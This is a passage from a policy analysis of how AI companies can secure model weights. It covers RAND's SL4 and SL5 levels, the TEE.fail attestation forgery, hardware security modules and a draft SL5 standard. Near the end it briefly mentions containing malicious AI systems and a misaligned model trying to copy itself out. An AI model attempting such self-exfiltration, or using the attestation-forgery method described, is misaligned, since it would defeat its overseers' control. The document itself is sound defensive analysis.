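TEE.fail is surprisingly cheap. Chuang and colleagues built their setup from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, which is RAND's budget for an amateur, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker also needs expertise, control of the operating system and a way into the building, so stealing weights is still not an amateur operation. The result is consistent with RAND's score of 1 for amateurs attacking physically protected hardware, because Intel and AMD don't claim to offer physical protection. It extends RAND's warning about physical attacks from GPUs to the CPUs beside them.

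### From the CPU to the GPU

TEE.fail also affects NVIDIA's system because the GPU depends on the CPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a confidential virtual machine on the CPU that holds the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU and has full privileges to configure the GPU. A customer therefore needs a valid attestation from both chips.

With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false statements about the CPU and present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Doing both let them run work on a GPU with no TEE protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation, without breaking into the GPU.

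The same forgery could cause a key service to send the weights' key to an unprotected machine, though the researchers didn't demonstrate this on a frontier model. RAND's condition that the key must originate inside the TEE and stay there would prevent this. But the company still has to put the weights into the TEE at some point, and if it relies on attestation to choose the machine, a forgery could lead it to put them on an unprotected one.

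This dependence remains with a newer GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a Blackwell system that relies on an attestation from Intel TDX, so an attacker with a stolen TDX key could try the same deception. The study measured speed and did not test the system against attackers.

### Do guarded data centres solve the problem?

Intel and AMD can reasonably reply that strangers can't install devices in servers at a well-run data centre. *TEE Anchor* also notes that tightly guarded sites are more resistant, because the attacks require someone to install a device on the machine. At SL4, RAND wants people and digital systems to guard every route to the weights, so that no one person or pair can reach them without further approval. It also bans unauthorised devices nearby. An outsider would find it very hard to carry out TEE.fail under those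 conditions.

This argument is good for a company that runs its own models in its own buildings, but weaker for one that rents machines. One reason to use confidential computing is to avoid trusting the cloud provider's staff, and the company still has to trust the provider if the TEE depends on it to keep attackers away from the memory slots. An attacker may not need much time either, since Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

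The argument fails almost completely for on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own site, because the guards there work for the party that might want to steal the weights. RAND also warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect the weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power to conduct domestic operations.

Chuang and colleagues suggest checking a machine's location, or releasing secrets only to specific CPUs known to be in secure places. The second option should suit an AI company, since it knows which machines it uses. A thief would then have to attack a processor on the approved list, because a key taken from any other processor would not work. But many designs still rely on the operator. *PAL*M* (2026), an attestation system for large AI models that uses Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100, considers attackers who try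 to learn the signing key, but it excludes attacks that use a device on the memory bus, which is how TEE.fail obtained a signing key.

None of these published attacks took weights from a deployed frontier system. TEE.fail's targets included blockchain services and a tool that adds a chat interface to a language model. The absence of such thefts is reassuring about what public researchers have done, but much less so about what states have done, because states have no reason to announce a successful theft.

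Physical security also does not stop attacks that need only software. *Unmitigated Risk* lists two attacks on Intel TDX from 2024, TDXdown and Heckler, and a flaw that Google found in 2025 in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. This is the kind of secret that TEE.fail obtained from Intel's chips, but here nobody has to enter the data centre. The attack may not work on processors newer than Milan, which dates from 2021.

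## The design for the highest security level and responses to the report

At SL4, a stolen key can be enough to steal the weights, because encrypted copies may exist outside the TEE. For SL5, the level meant to defend against top-priority state operations, RAND lets companies store the weights either on a network with no connection to the outside world or inside a stricter kind of TEE.

### A completely isolated network

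In the first option, people work with the weights in person, on machines that no outside network can reach. Several people must approve anything that leaves, including paper documents, and RAND expects this to happen rarely. Staff encrypt the data and carry it out on media that are easy to destroy, perhaps optical discs, each with room for at most a hundredth of the weights. No more than 50GB may leave per month by all routes combined. The main exception is the model itself, which may leave inside the special hardware of the second option.

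For a one-terabyte model, the 50GB monthly limit is much looser than SL4's example limit of 5 per cent a year, because it allows 600GB, or 60 per cent of the model, to leave each year. The two limits are equal for a 12-terabyte model. RAND also advises companies to assume that a thief will copy only four bits of each weight, because models compressed that far still work fairly well. A one-terabyte model with 16-bit weights would shrink to 250GB, which a thief could take out in five months. SL4's limit on network connections still applies at SL5 but doesn't cover discs, so for a model of this size the human reviewers matter more than the 50GB limit.

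This option suits training and the kinds of research that need direct access to the weights, but not a public chatbot, which users have to be able to reach.

### A hardware security module for models

For models that serve users, RAND proposes a variant of the hardware security module (HSM) that would hold a whole model instead of a key. It would run the model on request without releasing the weights.

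| | Confidential computing at SL4 | HSM-like device at SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay inside the TEE | The key that encrypts the weights | The weights themselves |
| What stops the TEE from outputting the weights | Audited and signed code | Limits built into the hardware |
| Permitted work | Inference | Inference and restricted fine-tuning |
| Physical protection | Some protection against physical attacks | A state-of-the-art tamperproof enclosure |

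These differences address two weaknesses of ordinary TEEs. An attacker who extracts a key through a side channel has no outside copy of the weights to decrypt. An attacker who steals a code-signing key can't use it to approve a program that outputs the weights, because the hardware has no function that outputs them. RAND still calls the protected part of the device a TEE, so the SL5 design is a stricter version of the same idea.

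The two options can also be combined. A company could train a model in the isolated network, load it into the devices there and then ship the devices to ordinary data centres. RAND expects all production models to run on such devices, including those on customers' premises.

The precedent for this design is the root certificate authority, whose private keys underpin the security of websites. RAND considers the approach "far more robust" than anything else in its report, partly because it leaves less room for configuration mistakes. But a root key is small and rarely used, while a large model fills many chips and uses its weights for every token. According to Gekker and colleagues, existing hardware security modules (HSMs) contain relatively simple chips, and the new device would need effectively a full GPU inside the enclosure. They add that decades of cryptographic research have gone into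 making HSM operations provably safe, and that nobody has done the equivalent for AI inference.

RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. It left open whether one device could copy its weights to another when demand rises, and whether and how GPUs should synchronise weights during training. It also didn't know how to stop weights from leaking through a model's answers or through gradients, the signals that adjust the weights. It concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

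RAND wrote that its SL5 list avoids solutions that "require novel research or for which feasibility is unknown". The HSM-like device seems inconsistent with this, because preventing leaks through answers and gradients is a research problem.

### The enclosure and "Security Level 6"

RAND asks for an enclosure that conforms to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6". FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has only four levels, so no device can meet the requirement as written or be tested against it. RAND may have meant Level 4, the highest, which requires a module to detect physical intrusion from any direction and erase its secrets.

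The mistake has limited effect, because RAND warns that conforming to the standard may not be sufficient and recommends specialised advice from national security agencies. Changing the 6 to a 4 wouldn't be enough to fix the recommendation. Gekker and colleagues say that FIPS 140-3 was not explicitly written with state attackers in mind. They call for a new specification that adds defences against electromagnetic and power analysis, and cite estimates that developing tamper resistance at this level would take 18 months to four years.

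Gekker and colleagues call their version of the device the "secure weight module". It would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. The weights would sit in memory that the owner can write only once, connected to the working memory by fixed paths, and a separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected. The simpler chip should be easier to verify mathematically than an ordinary GPU. It would only run inference, which avoids leaks through gradients, but fine-tuning would have to happen elsewhere. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 per cent and think the full module is probably several years from production.

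The experts they consulted ranked this module eighth among AI security priorities and confidential computing fourth. On a scale from −10 to 100, the module scored about 36 on average and confidential computing about 43. The experts agreed more about confidential computing, with a standard deviation of 0.52 on the original five-point scale, compared with 0.95 for the module.

Confidential computing and the module scored only 0.02 and 0.03 on cost-effectiveness, while a public library of security resources scored highest, at 2.29. The formula divides importance by effort and then by the number of existing projects plus one. A low score can therefore mean that the work is hard or that many projects already exist, and neither is much of a reason for an AI company to skip it. Only 14 people took part in the workshop that scored importance, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

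### From a benchmark to a draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) turns the SL5 goal into specific controls. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group whose acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. It adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chips. The aim is for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

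**Isolation.** The draft describes an "SL5 Network" with no external connections. It contains "Weight Enclaves", smaller networks for the systems that handle the weights directly. Each enclave sits in a single facility and has no direct network link to the others. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers must use encrypted physical media. These limits may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as a major open question.

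For confidential computing, the draft requires an AI accelerator to protect its contents even if an attacker controls the host computer. The accelerator must control what the host can read, store its own keys, prove its identity through attestation and encrypt its links to other accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues say that NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation depends on the CPU's TEE. The TEE.fail researchers exploited the same dependence to pass NVIDIA's attestation with a stolen Intel key.

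The draft also addresses a weakness in code signing that RAND's SL4 conditions don't explicitly describe. An attacker who controls the host might combine several approved operations, each harmless on its own, into a sequence that leaks data. To prevent this, the accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or the operations could be merged into larger programs that a company has verified as a whole.

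The draft requires tamper protection wherever confidential data appears unencrypted, including the accelerator's computing cores and memory. A device that detects tampering may erase its data. The draft leaves the exact mechanisms to each organisation and sets no FIPS level for accelerators. It requires FIPS 140-3 Level 3 only for the devices that encrypt traffic between facilities, and calls for two of these devices in series, from different suppliers.

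The SL5 Network differs most from RAND's proposal in having no publicly accessible components. RAND wanted the HSM-like device so that a company could serve the public at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Excluding public access makes SL5 more achievable, but it leaves unsolved how to run a public chatbot at that level.

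The draft also places fewer restrictions on the device and relies more on the building around it. Its accelerators can train models as well as run them, and signed code still controls much of what they do. RAND's device would permit only inference and restricted fine-tuning. To compensate, the draft requires both isolation and hardened accelerators, whereas RAND lets a company choose one storage option for each copy of the weights.

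Two smaller changes loosen the isolation. RAND wants nearly all work on the isolated network to happen on site, but the draft allows secure remote offices connected by encrypted links. The draft also replaces the 50GB limit with one that each organisation sets based on its model's size. That fixes the scaling problem, but Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled on thresholds.

### Nevo's case for a government programme

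Companies may not build any of this on their own. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo proposed a US government programme lasting two to three years. His reasons were that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if somebody steals or sabotages its model, and that a company falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security.

On hardware, Nevo wants the government to share anti-tamper technology that it has kept to itself. He also wants public research agencies to fund confidential computing and protection against advanced physical and side-channel attacks. The government would start with small pilot facilities that can run models but not pretrain them. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through public-private partnerships.

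Nevo presents this as a way for the country to have the tools ready if a model turns out to need them, while letting companies carry on as before. The pilot facilities could also take in a model that proved dangerous after training. But a state might already have copied the model while it was stored less securely, and moving the original to a more secure facility wouldn't undo the theft.

### What AI companies have done

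There is much more evidence of companies citing RAND's levels or planning to use confidential computing than of companies running their best models with it.

Google DeepMind has made the most public use of security levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. In February 2025 it recommended a security level for each (Google DeepMind, 2025). Nevo objected that a model which substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties would get only SL2, which doesn't protect against crime syndicates or insiders. A later revision assigned Security Level 4, the framework's highest, to models that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

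The April 2026 version partly meets Nevo's objection. It raises the level for misuse risks to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, as the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains. However, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer had weak security, each could call its own adequate on that basis. Google DeepMind rightly argues that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, but it is also describing the race that Nevo wants the government to stop.

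Other commitments are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to adopt measures based on RAND's report "if and when" its models prove proficient in certain dangerous areas. The promise does not specify a security level, and the evaluation gave the company 0 per cent for quantitative containment thresholds.

Gekker and colleagues say that leading companies "independently" identified confidential computing as essential. They cite OpenAI's 2024 call to extend trusted computing to AI accelerators, Anthropic's white paper with Pattern Labs, and the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, which specified confidential computing for the highest-risk models. They add that safety policies require stronger controls, "possibly including" confidential computing, starting at ASL-4, one of the upper levels on Anthropic's scale of model risk.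 Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also cite RAND's report and list encrypted processing among the defences available to a developer. Their paper sets out Google DeepMind's research approach, not a finished system.

"Independently" is probably too strong, because the companies may have shaped RAND's recommendation as much as they followed it. RAND interviewed 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and Pattern Labs employed one of the report's authors. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework came out in the same month as RAND's report.

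Gekker and colleagues see a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. They describe two collaborations as under way, one between Microsoft and OpenAI on Azure and the other between Amazon and Anthropic on Amazon's cloud. A working service would be good evidence that the technology is ready to use, but it would reach SL4 only if it also met RAND's conditions on physical protection, keys and code.

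### Objections to the report

*Guillotine* (2025), a paper about containing malicious AI systems, criticizes RAND for giving no detailed technical proposals for implementing its levels, and for addressing the theft of weights instead of the broader problem of confining a dangerous model. The first criticism is largely fair for SL5, where RAND describes the most important device in one page. It is less fair for SL4, where RAND set specific conditions for the TEE. RAND could reply to the second criticism that it chose a narrow subject on purpose. Some of its measures, such as limits on output, would also slow down a model trying to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues have since added misaligned models to the list of threats, though their first draft contains no measures specific to such models.

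The levels are also hard to check, and Gekker and colleagues include them among the frameworks for which regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance. This matters more now that companies cite security levels in their safety policies, because an outsider learns little from a company's claim to be at SL3 if nobody has tested it. RAND said its benchmarks were not a standard, and a company can still reasonably use them to find gaps in its defences.

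RAND's interviewees disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would significantly hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND replies that better interfaces would let researchers do most of their work without full access to the weights. It concedes that many current workflows don't fit this approach, including those that use popular software for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. Researchers could still use that software inside an isolated network, but they would have to work on site and leave their devices at the door, so some of the burden would fall on safety research.

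SL5 may also rely too much on hardware. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. RAND wants companies to buy only from suppliers that highly reliable sources have vetted, and to verify the design of critical components mathematically. Both would help, but a proof that the design is correct doesn't show that the factory followed it.
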